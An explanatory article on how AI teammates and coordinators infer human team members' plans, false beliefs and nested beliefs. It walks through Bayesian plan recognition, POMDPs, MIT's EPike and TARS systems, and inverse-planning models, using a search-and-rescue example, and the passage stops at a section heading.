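# How AI assistants infer teammates' plans and beliefs in mixed human-AI teams

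## What an assistant has to work out about a team

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) found that researchers use the term for settings as different as checking faces at the door of a restricted building and taking aerial reconnaissance photographs. Team members seldom see everything the others see and do, which researchers call partial observability, so they can end up acting on different ideas of the plan. Several research groups have built AI assistants to detect and correct these differences. Such an assistant can observe only what the members do and say, so it has to infer their plans and beliefs.

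Suppose Ana, Ben and a robot are searching a damaged office building for injured people. Ana sees Ben walk towards room 2, assumes he will search it, and moves on to room 5. But Ben stops to help the robot past some rubble. When he later sees Ana come back along the corridor, he assumes she has searched room 2. Nobody has searched it, but Ana and Ben each think the other has, so neither has a reason to. *AI assistant monitors teamwork to promote effective collaboration*, MIT AeroAstro's account of an AI coordinator built at MIT, gives missed areas and duplicated effort as examples of the problems such a system should catch.

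An assistant watching this team might need to infer four things about Ana. Her goal is the outcome she is working towards, finding everyone who is hurt. Her intent is her current subtask, searching room 5. She also has beliefs about the world, for instance that no one is left in room 2, and beliefs about the plan and the other members, for instance that room 2 was Ben's to search.

Knowing the members' goal doesn't help the assistant, because all three have the same one. Knowing their intent helps a little, since it shows that nobody is heading for room 2, but that would also be true if Ben had searched it. The assistant needs to know why Ana is staying away, because the reason determines which message would help. She needs a fact about the door if she thinks rubble blocks it, or a fact about Ben if she thinks he has been inside. In the 2024 MIT doctoral thesis *Effective Teamwork Using a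 Theory of Mind Over Plans*, Zhang argues that earlier systems concentrated on beliefs about the state of the world, whereas people carrying out a task mostly think about which plans would work and which one the team is following.

### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Theory of mind is the psychological term for the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the idea in a study of chimpanzees. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them yields predictions about behaviour. Their chimpanzee, Sarah, watched videotapes of a man failing to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. One explanation they considered was that Sarah attributed a purpose to the man but no knowledge of his own, and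 picked what she would have done in his place. They described this as a theory of mind restricted to purpose. An assistant with the same restriction would recognise that Ana and Ben both want every room searched, but would wrongly expect one of them to go into room 2.

For software, "theory of mind" usually means something more modest than recognising that people have minds. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Human Teams to Infer False Beliefs*, Soares, Pyarelal and Barnard (2021) built an AI agent that follows three people searching a virtual building. Its design assumes that people have minds, and the agent tries to infer what they believe.

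A false belief is something a team member wrongly takes to be true. The standard test of whether a child understands false beliefs is a story, retold in The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*. Sally puts a ball in a basket and goes outside, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. To give the right answer, the basket, the child must separate where Sally thinks the ball is from where it really is. Baron-Cohen (1985) credits Wimmer and Perner with showing, two years earlier, that a normal four-year-old can do this. Soares and colleagues planted a false belief in each of their three-player teams. Players could leave numbered markers outside rooms, and one player on each team received a key with the meanings of markers 1 and 2 swapped. That player would read "no victim here" where a teammate had signalled a victim. The players did not know that their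 keys might differ.

A nested belief is a belief about another person's belief. "Ana thinks Ben is covering room 2" is one, because Ben would have to have covering the room in mind himself. Another layer can change what happens next. If Ben knew that Ana thought this, he would speak up. Premack and Woodruff, who give the example "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win", estimate that people can comfortably handle about four steps. The number of combinations grows quickly even before that limit. A team of three has six of the form "Ana thinks that Ben thinks", and twelve with one more "thinks".

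People in practised teams rarely reason through such chains, because they already understand the job in compatible ways. Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse (1993), in *Shared mental models in expert team decision making*, named this compatible understanding of the task, the plan and each other's roles a shared mental model, a term still in use. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) explain that medical and military teams need one because their members work fast, under changing conditions, and have to anticipate one another's needs and actions. Zhang and Williams (2023), in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, define it more narrowly, in a form a program can use, as the set of plans that would achieve the team's goals. They also point out that people who trained separately may lack a shared model because they follow different conventions,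 and that any team can lose one when a member discovers an obstacle that rules out a plan the others still think is open.

Teammates can share a model of their work that is wrong. Ana and Ben both believe that room 2 is done, when it isn't, and disagree only about who did it. An assistant that only compared their views of the room would miss the error, so it has to check the members' beliefs against the facts as well as against each other. A shared model that is accurate at first can also become outdated. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that AI systems which choose and revise their own course of action over many steps make this problem worse, because what the team understood earlier may no longer fit what the AI is doing later.

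Common knowledge is stricter still. Everyone must know something, know that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the difference with a class in which every student has privately heard that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. Once one of them says it aloud, everyone also knows that the others know, which changes what the students can expect of each other even though they have learned nothing new about the instructor.

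If an assistant tells Ana and Ben in separate private messages that room 2 is still unsearched, each may set off for it without knowing that the other has been told. If it uses a channel that both know they share, each knows the other has been told, but they still have to work out which of them should go. Who can see the AI's output is therefore a basic fact about any such system, but published studies often omit it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, read 86 papers on human-AI teaming and AI-supported collaboration in full, and only 20 of them specified who could see the output.

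### From actions back to plans

A planning program takes a goal and a set of possible actions and finds a sequence of steps that reaches the goal. Plan recognition does the reverse, starting from the steps someone has taken and inferring which plan would have produced them.

*Coordination in Human-Robot Teams Using Mental Modeling and Plan Recognition*, by Talamadupula, Briggs and colleagues, begins with a simple case in which the robot already knows its teammate's goal. A commander is on the way to treat casualties in room 5, and somebody asks the robot to bring a medical kit to room 1, at the other end of a long hallway. One kit is in room 2 and another is in room 4. The robot's software gives the commander's presumed goal and beliefs to an ordinary planner, which predicts that the commander will pick up the kit in room 4 on the way, so the robot should fetch the one in room 2. But if the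 kit in room 4 arrived only a moment ago, the prediction reverses even though the goal is the same, because the commander probably knows only about the kit in room 2 and will walk the length of the hallway to get it.

More often the observer has several candidate goals and has to weigh them. The usual tool is Bayes' rule. In words, the probability of a hypothesis after an observation is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were true. Writing $h$ for the hypothesis, which may be a goal, a plan or a belief, and $o$ for the observation:

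$$P(h \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(o)}$$

The denominator $P(o)$ is the overall probability of the observation, and makes the probabilities of all the competing hypotheses add up to one.

The difficult term is $P(o \mid h)$, the probability that a person with this goal would act in this way. Talamadupula and colleagues estimate it using a method from Ramirez and Geffner. For each candidate goal, a planner finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not. The method sets the likelihood of the actions at $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, where $\Delta$ is the second plan's cost minus the first's, and the constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the person is assumed to favour lower-cost plans. The likelihood is one half when the costs are equal and approaches one as the actions save more. The method does not require the person to be perfectly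 rational.

When several states of mind predict the same action about equally well, observing the action barely changes their probabilities, and better arithmetic will not fix this. For example, Ana would walk past room 2 whether she thought it was empty, thought Ben had searched it, or meant to come back.

Teammates' behaviour can supply some of the missing evidence. The system in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (2011) follows a team by listening to its routine messages, and relies on the idea that members ideally agree about their joint plans. If one member of a transport group reports that it has begun the transport step, the monitor raises its estimate of the probability that the rest of the group has begun too. It can therefore infer a lot from a few messages. Linking every member's state to every other's would take $N(N-1)/2$ connections for each joint plan in a team of $N$, or 45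 for a team of ten. But the method depends on agreement within the team, and in Ana and Ben's case, assuming that members agree about who is doing what would hide the fault.

### Choosing an action under uncertainty

Inference leaves the assistant with probabilities, and it still has to decide whether to speak. Many researchers frame that decision as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of choosing actions when the true state of affairs is uncertain. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six parts, which translate to a team as follows:

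- a set of states the world might be in, which for a team can include what each member believes;
- a set of actions, such as sending a message, asking a question or staying silent;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward function, which gives the expected immediate benefit or cost of an action in a state;
- a set of observations that the AI might receive;
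- an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to.

The AI never sees the state directly. It keeps a probability for every possible state and updates these by Bayes' rule after each action and observation. Researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. The belief state is the AI's own, whereas Ana's and Ben's beliefs are part of what the AI is estimating. Even an uneventful observation can change the probabilities. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent is in a row of four squares, one of which is a recognisable goal. It starts out equally likely to be in any of the other three, and its moves succeed nine times in ten. After it tries to move east twice and doesn't see the goal either time, the probability that it is in the easternmost square has risen from one third to 0.736.

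The aim in a POMDP is to choose actions that bring the most reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less. POMDPs are attractive for an assistant because they treat actions that gather information the same way as actions that change the world. Asking Ben a question takes him a few seconds and may settle who has room 2, so the assistant weighs that time against the value of the answer, as it would for any other choice. *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) combined POMDPs with theory of mind to advise search teams. Zhang's coordinator uses a variant that holds back until the estimated risk of failure passes a set threshold.

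The main obstacle is the number of possible states. The methods Kaelbling and colleagues describe need a list of every state. Ten rooms, each searched or unsearched, give 1,024 states. Including whether each of three members thinks each room has been searched raises the total to about a trillion, without counting members' beliefs about each other's beliefs. Practical systems have to approximate, or limit in advance what members might believe.

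### AI teammates and AI coordinators

An AI teammate does part of the task alongside the other members, like the robot in the search team. An AI coordinator watches the team and sends messages without doing the task itself; some researchers call it a coach or an advisor. (Whether "teammate" is a fair word for any AI is in dispute.)

A teammate can often repair a misunderstanding by acting. For example, a robot could search room 2 without saying anything. In an example from Zhang and Williams, a robot has to fetch a mug if its human partner chooses coffee and a glass if the partner chooses juice, and it can wait to see which drink the person picks up. But a robot usually has only one participant's view, so it may miss what others do. Zhang and Williams's model avoids this problem by assuming that every team member sees every action.

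The coordinator typically sees more than any one teammate but has fewer ways to act. The agent that Soares and colleagues built receives what is in each of the three players' fields of view and every marker they place, which is more than any single player knows. *ASIST*, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA to develop AI with basic social skills for teams, planned a common testbed with set channels for agents to sense the team and others for communicating with it. Even so, a coordinator with a video feed can see what was in front of Ana but not whether she noticed it. It can change the outcome only by an intervention, a message that alters what somebody believes or does.

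Coordinators also differ in authority. Hughes and Habli borrow a distinction from team psychology between managing others, which means directing their work, and advising them without having authority over them. "Nobody has searched room 2" is advice, while "Ben, search room 2" may be an order, depending on whether Ben is free to ignore it. The MIT coordinator can send both kinds of message and can also ask questions.

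The label "human-AI teaming" is a poor guide to whether a study examines how several people work together. Shi and colleagues contrast two studies with that label, one of an endoscopist who reviews videos with AI support and one of a simulated intensive-care team that coordinates with an AI agent. Only the intensive-care study has direct evidence about how several people coordinate. Of the 27 studies in their audit that paired one person with an AI, 14 still used the vocabulary of teams or collaboration. A good result from such a pair is little evidence that an AI could have worked out Ana's and Ben's plans and beliefs.

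### Competing positions

Researchers disagree about how an assistant should work out what its teammates plan and believe. Some model beliefs explicitly by writing down the possible plans and what each member might believe about them. This makes it possible to identify the exact belief at fault, but only if it was included in the model. Others infer beliefs statistically from what people see and do. A third group learns a team's habits from recordings of past teamwork, which avoids having to write out every plan by hand. Language models may be able to infer intentions from ordinary conversation and descriptions of events, without a purpose-built model of the task. Team members, both human and AI, can also reduce the need for inference by stating their plans and answering questions when something is unclear. Some critics would not give AI the supervisory role at all, however good its inferences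 become.

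## Modelling what each member believes about the plan

A team whose members are all capable and want the same outcome can still fail if they disagree about which plans are possible. Yuening Zhang and Brian Williams at MIT conclude that an assistant needs an explicit model of what each member believes about the plan. It can then predict the mistakes those beliefs will lead to and look for a message that would prevent them. Their work produced EPike, an AI teammate, in 2023 and TARS, an AI coordinator, in 2024. TARS uses probabilities to decide whether a misunderstanding is serious enough to mention.

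### Pike and its assumption of common knowledge

EPike takes its name and basic approach from Pike, a program that controls a robot working with a person. *Watching and Acting Together* (Levine and Williams, 2018) describes how Pike chooses the robot's actions based on the preconditions of each step, the time limits, unexpected disturbances and the choices either partner has already made. Levine and Williams note that earlier research mostly treated recognising a person's intent and adapting to it as separate problems, whereas Pike does both in one calculation. Each choice the person makes rules out some of the remaining plans, and the robot follows one of those left.

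In Zhang and Williams's drinks task, coffee has to go in a mug and juice in a glass. If Ana takes the human's role, she chooses the drink and the robot fetches the container. When she picks up the coffee, the robot can rule out every plan that uses the glass, so it fetches the mug without either of them needing to speak.

Suppose Ana doesn't know the rule and thinks any drink can go in any container. If the robot takes the mug first, Pike treats coffee as settled, because the rule allows nothing else, but Ana still thinks juice is an option. Pike cannot anticipate her mistake, because it stores a single set of feasible plans and assumes that set is common knowledge.

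### Worlds made of constraints

EPike (short for "Epistemic Pike", where "epistemic" means "concerning knowledge") models the team in conditional doxastic logic, a formal language for describing what agents believe and what they would believe if they learned something new. Zhang and Williams chose this logic over standard epistemic logic because it can represent false beliefs and how people revise them.

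The logic works with possible worlds, which are alternative ways things might be. A world usually lists facts, such as whether a door is open. In EPike each world is a set of constraints on the plan. Ana's misunderstanding takes two worlds to describe:

- World 1 contains the rule about drinks and containers, so it allows two plans, coffee in the mug and juice in the glass. This is the true world.
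- World 2 lacks the rule, so it allows all four combinations.

Each agent ranks the worlds by how plausible it finds them, and believes whatever is true in all of its top-ranked worlds. Ana ranks World 2 above World 1, so she believes that juice in the mug would be fine. The robot considers only World 1. The rankings give only an order, so they don't record how much more plausible Ana finds World 2.

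"Conditional" refers to what an agent would believe given new information. The notation $B_a^{\psi}\varphi$ means "agent $a$ believes $\varphi$ given $\psi$". It is true if, among the worlds $a$ considers where $\psi$ is true, $\varphi$ holds in the most plausible. Ana doesn't currently believe in World 1, but she will fall back on it if something rules out World 2. If World 1 were missing from her ranking, no evidence could lead her to it.

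Rankings can also express beliefs about beliefs. In the following formula $R$ is the robot, $H$ is the human, and $sat$ means that the constraints leave a combination open:

$$B_R\,\neg sat(\text{mug} \wedge \text{juice}) \;\wedge\; B_R B_H\, sat(\text{mug} \wedge \text{juice})$$

In words, the robot believes that juice cannot go in the mug and that Ana thinks it can. The model also represents what Ana believes about the robot's beliefs. In World 2, the robot doesn't know of any rule either, so Ana believes that the robot shares her view, and she has no reason to check with it before opening the fridge.

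EPike's description of a task lists the decisions to be made, the physical actions that follow from each decision, who performs each action, and which actions must come before others. Zhang and Williams assume that the members agree on all of this and differ only about the constraints. They also assume that one of the worlds given to EPike at the start is the true one.

Because the worlds contain constraints on plans, EPike can talk about plans, for example by telling Ana that the mug has to go with the coffee. Zhang and Williams compare this with model reconciliation, in which a robot explains the differences between how it works and how a person thinks it works. They point out that most of that research treats the person as an observer with little part in the task.

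### How actions and messages change the model

When the robot picks up the mug, EPike adds that fact to every world. In World 1 only coffee remains possible, while in World 2 both drinks do. If Ana then takes the juice, World 1 contains a contradiction, which represents a failed task in EPike. World 2 contains no contradiction, so Ana believes the drink is ready. Actions are also evidence about beliefs. EPike assumes people do only what they think is feasible, so anyone who sees Ana take the juice learns that she thought it was feasible.

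Announcing an intent adds a choice to every world. If the robot says that they are making coffee, only coffee plans are left in either world, and the robot can safely fetch the mug. Ana still doesn't know the rule, but that can no longer cause a problem. The robot can make this announcement because EPike doesn't assign decisions to particular agents, even though Ana will pick up the drink. A person who wanted juice might not accept the announcement so easily.

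An explanation addresses the false belief itself. The robot says coffee has to go with the mug, and EPike treats this as a public announcement that the robot believes the rule. Agents in the model cannot lie, and in World 2 the robot would not believe the rule, so the announcement eliminates World 2 and leaves Ana with World 1. Whether an explanation succeeds depends on the ranking EPike started with. The model can also represent an Ana who doesn't trust the robot, for instance by giving her a world in which the robot believes the rule but is wrong.

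Questions help when the robot itself lacks information. Suppose Ana has already chosen a drink but the robot doesn't know which. Its model contains two equally plausible worlds, one in which she has chosen coffee and one in which she has chosen juice. When she answers its question, the robot learns which world it is in. Because every message is public, everyone else on the team learns her choice too.

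Zhang and Williams limit explanations and questions to whether a constraint is part of the task, or what somebody believes about that. They exclude what follows from several constraints together, so the robot can explain to Ana that coffee goes with the mug, but she has to work out for herself that juice is no longer possible.

### Looking three actions ahead

EPike updates its model whenever anyone acts, then checks the state of the task. If the task has failed, it explains the failure to anyone who might not know. If it cannot tell whether the task has failed, it looks for someone to ask. If the task has succeeded, it makes sure the others know. Otherwise it searches for the best next step, which may be a physical action, a message or waiting.

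EPike uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and spends most of its time on the promising ones, because there are usually too many to examine them all. It looks ahead until the team has taken three more physical actions. A continuation scores 0 if the task fails, and 1 if the task succeeds or has not failed by the third action. Because messages take up people's time and attention, EPike multiplies the score by 0.9 for each explanation or question and by 0.85 for each announcement of intent. Zhang and Williams expect these published values to vary with the application.

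To simulate a continuation, EPike has to predict what Ana will do, which depends on her beliefs. It scores each of her options twice, once according to her beliefs and once according to the world being simulated. It assumes that she chooses among the options that score best under her beliefs, then uses the scores of those options in the simulated world. When the robot is unsure which world it is in, it judges its own options by the worst case.

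A simplified calculation shows how the discounts lead to different behaviour. Suppose the robot has to fetch the container before Ana picks her drink. If it silently takes the mug, Ana is as likely to choose juice as coffee, so the action scores about 0.5 (ignoring the chance that the robot explains the rule before she reaches the fridge). Waiting scores 0, because Ana cannot move first. Announcing coffee and then taking the mug scores 0.85. Explaining the rule first has the highest score, 0.9, so the robot does that. But if Ana can pick her drink first, the robot can wait and fetch the matching container. That scores 1 with no discount, so the robot says nothing and does not correct her false belief.

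EPike also gives a score of 0 to any action or announcement that would force another member to revise her beliefs without an explanation. If the robot is about to do something Ana thinks is impossible, it has to explain first. The rule covers only the robot's own behaviour, so Ana may still surprise the robot.

### Tests against Pike

Zhang and Williams compared EPike with Pike in four domains: variations on the drinks task, word puzzles, search and rescue, and randomly generated sequences of actions. Each test paired two copies of the same program, so no people took part. Their version of Pike was a simplified EPike that assumed its partner shared its beliefs, and it lacked some features of the original Pike, such as scheduling.

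The researchers ran each hand-written case 20 times with no time limit. In the random cases, the two agents disagreed about zero to three constraints, and the researchers varied how long the search could run. EPike failed less often than Pike at every time limit and, given enough time, also succeeded more often. With short time limits, EPike sometimes neither succeeded nor failed, because a run can end with both agents waiting for the other to act.

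Zhang and Williams trace these stalled runs to three causes. The search may run out of time before it finds a good step. EPike may conclude that the task will fail whatever it does, for example because its partner would not trust an explanation. Or EPike may wrongly expect its partner to move. They suggest letting EPike take its next best action after a long wait. Whether stalling is better than making a mistake depends on the task. Stalling does little harm in the drinks task, but a search team that stands still may lose a victim, just as a team that skips a room may.

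With the search fixed at 500 simulations, EPike's running time rose with the size of the task. It also rose steeply with the number of constraints on which the agents disagreed, so EPike is slowest for the teams that need it most. Pike was faster throughout, though EPike came close when the agents had common knowledge of the plan.

The results are good evidence that wrongly assuming common knowledge causes failures, and that a program can avoid many of them by tracking who believes what. They are weaker evidence about human teams. EPike received a description of its partner's possible beliefs before each task, and its partner chose actions by the same method that EPike used to predict them. A person's choices may not follow that method. The tests also did not compare EPike with a much simpler policy, such as having the robot state every rule at the start.

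### When members cannot see what others do

EPike uses epistemic planning, in which a plan can aim to change what agents know or believe as well as the physical world. Such planning is usually based on dynamic epistemic logic, which describes how knowledge and beliefs change with each action and observation. Unrestricted epistemic planning is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case, so working systems limit the problem. EPike looks only three physical actions ahead. It also assumes that everybody sees every action, which is rarely true of a team spread across a building.

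Other planners drop that assumption. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024) describes a planner that keeps the person's beliefs separate from the robot's. The person's beliefs can become outdated because she may miss what the robot has done, depending on whether the two are in the same place. When she needs a fact to continue, the planner considers having her ask the robot or having the robot tell her. It may leave false beliefs uncorrected if they don't affect the task. For the search team, this would mean telling Ana about room 2 but not correcting her about which stairwell Ben used.

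*Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) applies dynamic epistemic logic to robots that lose contact with one another. Each robot keeps acting on its beliefs about what the others believe, and revises them when it observes something new. When it needs to communicate, it travels to a place where it can.

Members who see things at different times may still form a common belief. *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can* (2024) gives the example of two agents who look into a box with a number inside. Each can tell when the other is looking, but they never look at the same time. The paper argues that if the agents have memory, they can have a common belief that the number is less than three, even though they lack common knowledge of it. Common belief is enough for them to act together, but it can be false because the number may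 have changed since one of them last looked.

### TARS and the risk of failure

TARS is for teams whose members cannot see all of each other's actions. Zhang describes it in her thesis and in *Risk-Bounded Online Team Interventions via Theory of Mind*, a 2024 conference paper she wrote with Williams, Sungkweon Hong, Tianmin Shu and Paul Robertson. MIT AeroAstro traces the idea to a 2018 research cruise around Hawaii, where Zhang saw that crew members mapping the seabed could have different understandings of which tasks remained.

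When actions are hidden, there are many more possibilities for what each member believes. EPike's rankings don't show how likely these are, and a coordinator that prepared for the worst of them would probably interrupt constantly. TARS instead keeps a probability for each possible state of the team's beliefs. It estimates the risk that the team will fail and intervenes only when that risk exceeds a preset limit. Zhang aims for the team to succeed with as little communication as possible.

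Levine's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Risk-bounded coordination of human-robot teams through concurrent intent recognition and adaptation*, had already brought probabilities and risk into this line of work with a successor to Pike. In this system, the robot keeps probabilities for what its human partner intends. It continually assesses the risk of failure, chooses actions that are safe enough, asks questions that would reduce its uncertainty and warns early when failure is likely. It saves time by ignoring extremely unlikely scenarios. Levine's probabilities concern one person's intentions, whereas those in TARS concern what team members believe about the plan and about each other.

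Zhang frames the coordinator's choice as a chance-constrained POMDP, which is a POMDP with an upper limit on the probability of failure. The definition in Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, can be written as follows:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(b_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;b_0\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\pi}(\text{failure at any step}\mid b_0)\le\Delta$$

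Here $\pi$ is a policy, a rule that selects an action for every belief state. The belief state at step $t$ is $b_t$ and the action is $a_t$. The expected reward is $R$, and the factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The left-hand side selects the policy with the highest expected total reward. The right-hand side excludes any policy whose execution risk, the probability of failing at some point, is greater than $\Delta$.

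An ordinary POMDP handles failure by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The designer has to decide how many unnecessary messages are as bad as one missed victim, then adjust the penalty until the system behaves sensibly. Moss and colleagues argue that people find it more natural to state an acceptable probability of failure, as the aviation and finance industries already do. Somebody still has to choose this probability, $\Delta$, but a rescue commander can understand and dispute it.

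### An invented example

Suppose a coordinator is watching Ana and Ben. From what it has seen, it estimates a probability of 0.25 that each thinks the other has room 2 and that nobody will search it. The limit, $\Delta$, is 0.10. Staying silent would break the limit, so the coordinator considers telling Ben that the room is still unsearched. It expects him to misread such a message one time in five. If he understands it, he searches the room. If he misreads it, nothing changes. The remaining risk is

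$$0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.05$$

which is within the limit, so the coordinator sends the message.

If Ben had been likely to misread half of all messages, the remaining risk would have been 0.125, and the coordinator would have needed something more reliable, such as asking him to confirm. Sometimes no available action satisfies the limit. Moss and colleagues handle this by letting their program adjust the limit during the search. This keeps the program working, but the risk may be higher than the designer asked for.

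The limit covers the whole task. Moss and colleagues combine a present risk $p$ with a later risk $p'$ as $p+(1-p)p'$, assuming the two are independent. Two rooms that each carry a risk of 0.05 total 0.0975, just below the limit. A third such room raises the total to about 0.14. A coordinator that judged each room separately would approve all three messages and exceed the limit.

Now suppose the estimated risk for a single room had been 0.08. Silence would satisfy the limit, so a coordinator whose reward only penalized messages would say nothing, even though one short message would reduce the risk to 0.016. The designer can avoid this by also rewarding success. *Socratic* (2025), which learns a team's habits from recordings, instead intervenes when the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks of interrupting by a set margin.

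Finding the best policy is also slow. RAO\*, an established algorithm for chance-constrained POMDPs, can underestimate the risk while it is still searching, according to *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018). This happens because it assigns optimistic values to situations it has not examined yet. A coordinator using RAO\* that had to answer before the search was complete might choose a message that exceeds the risk limit.

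### Tests of TARS and the beliefs it starts from

Zhang reports that TARS was effective in her empirical evaluation and in VirtualHome, a simulated household. MIT AeroAstro describes a 3D simulation of the drinks task in which EPike controlled the robot and the coordinator watched. The robot was sometimes wrong about its human partner or the task, and the coordinator consistently stepped in to tell it what the human intended, so that it brought the right container. The simulation shows that the coordinator can find and correct a false belief in a small task, but not how often it would interrupt a human team unnecessarily or whether people would follow its messages.

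TARS also considers only the possible beliefs that its designer listed in advance. Suppose Ana is avoiding room 2 because she heard the ceiling crack, and the designer never listed that explanation. Bayes' rule would still divide all the probability among the listed explanations, so TARS might calculate that she very probably thinks Ben has searched the room. It would then tell her that he hasn't, and she would still stay away. The real risk can therefore be well above the limit even when the calculated risk is below it. The MIT group hopes to use machine learning to generate new hypotheses during a task. It also wants to represent more complicated plans and reduce computation.

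*Are you with me?* (2026) sorts the differences that appear in a team's conversations into four kinds, which suggests what such a list would have to cover. Members may contradict each other, as when a team leader expects the east wing to collapse in 30 minutes and the safety officer thinks it is stable for two hours. One member may lack a belief that another has, such as a hazardous-materials specialist's knowledge of where protective gear is needed. A belief may also be false, or it may be unsupported, like a searcher's report of tapping sounds that no one else heard and no sensor recorded. EPike's worlds handle the first three kinds well, and Ana's ignorance of the drinks rule is an example of the second. Unsupported beliefs are harder because EPike requires the true world to be among its options, and nobody yet knows whether the tapping was real.

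Even with a complete list, the coordinator will sometimes choose the wrong belief, and a message based on that choice can do harm. Telling Ben to go to room 2 when Ana is already on her way there may leave another room empty. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) calculate how accurate a coordinator must be for acting on its inferences to be better than doing nothing. In their simplest model, if the harm from acting on a wrong inference is $k$ times the benefit from acting on a correct one, acting helps on average only when the coordinator's accuracy exceeds $k/(1+k)$. That threshold is 50% when the harm and the benefit are equal, and 80% when the harm is four times as large. Because the required accuracy depends on the task as well as on the coordinator, this result supports Zhang's decision to tie interventions to the risk of failure rather than to confidence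 in an inference.

But the same paper shows how a risk estimate can go wrong. Suppose the coordinator stays silent because it expects both Ana and Ben to check room 2, and each prediction has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 4% chance that nobody checks the room, which is within a limit of 10%. If a single blurred camera image misleads the coordinator about both of them, that chance can be as high as 20%. A POMDP can represent this dependence only if its designer includes the shared cause.

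Beaumaster and Schrater observed the problem in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. They tested a program that used Bayesian inference to work out which conventions its teammates were following, and its mistakes tended to affect several players at once. They divided their data in 20 ways and compared two methods of deciding when the program was safe to use. A rule that relied on accuracy approved significantly harmful uses in 17 of the 20 divisions. A test that also measured how harmful errors were and how often they occurred together did so in one.

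Some recent systems still infer mental states, but simpler ones. Bortoletto, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ProToM*, built a facilitator that infers each agent's goal and advises individual agents on how to help others. It is meant for agents with independent goals, whereas TARS assumes a common task. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, estimate what a person believes about a household from what a robot observes as the two move through it. They evaluated the method in a realistic simulation and extended it to a physical robot, which takes it closer to everyday conditions than the published tests of EPike. However, it infers beliefs about the state of the house, not about the plan.

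## Inferring beliefs from what people see and do

If Ana heads down a corridor, finds it blocked and turns back, an observer can infer that she expected it to be open. This inference assumes that she acts sensibly on what she wants and believes. Bayesian theory of mind uses the same assumption to predict how a person would act under each combination of beliefs and desires, then applies Bayes' rule to find the combinations that best explain what the person did. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes this approach as the mainstream way for software to handle uncertainty about mental states.

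The central step is inverse planning, a kind of plan recognition that infers mental states from actions. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed it in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009) as an account of how people understand each other's behaviour. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011), they extended it to infer beliefs and desires together. An observer often needs both, because someone who walks past a room may not want what is inside or may not know it is there.

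### A walk to lunch

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) explains the method with the example of a student who wants lunch from a food truck. Trucks can park in two spots on campus. From his office door he can see a Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched an animation of this concluded that he most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck in the far spot. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so a program that looked only for an object he was walking towards could not identify his goal.

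The model combines three predictions: what the student can see from where he stands, how this changes his beliefs, and what he will then do to get what he wants. For a single action it can be written as follows:

$$P(B_0,B_1,D,V,S\mid A)\;\propto\; P(A\mid B_1,D)\;P(B_1\mid V,B_0)\;P(V\mid S)\;P(B_0,D,S)$$

Here $S$ is the situation, $V$ is what the student sees, $B_0$ and $B_1$ are his beliefs before and after seeing it, $D$ is his desires and $A$ is his action. The first factor makes actions that serve his desires more probable without ruling out mistakes. The last factor is the observer's estimate before the student acts.

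An observer who knows what was in front of the student can use this model to infer what he now believes. If she knows only where he walked, she can still use it to infer what he must have believed.

Baker and colleagues compared the model's conclusions with those of 16 people across 73 scenarios. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A version that assumed the student always knew where the trucks were could not predict the belief judgements at all. But a simple rule based on the direction of movement predicted them about as well as the full model (0.77), though it did much worse on desires (0.62). The full model had a clearer advantage in a second experiment, in which people had to work out where hidden food carts were from how someone searched for them. Its correlation with people's answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the movement rule.

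These figures measure agreement with human observers. The student was a triangle on a screen and had no real beliefs, so neither the observers' inferences nor the model's could be checked against the truth. The researchers also excluded five scenarios in which the triangle's behaviour made no sense for a rational agent. Real teammates will sometimes behave like that, if only because people often act from habit, as Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) note in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* describes the model as successful, at least in constrained settings with few possible beliefs and desires.

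### Probabilities instead of ranked worlds

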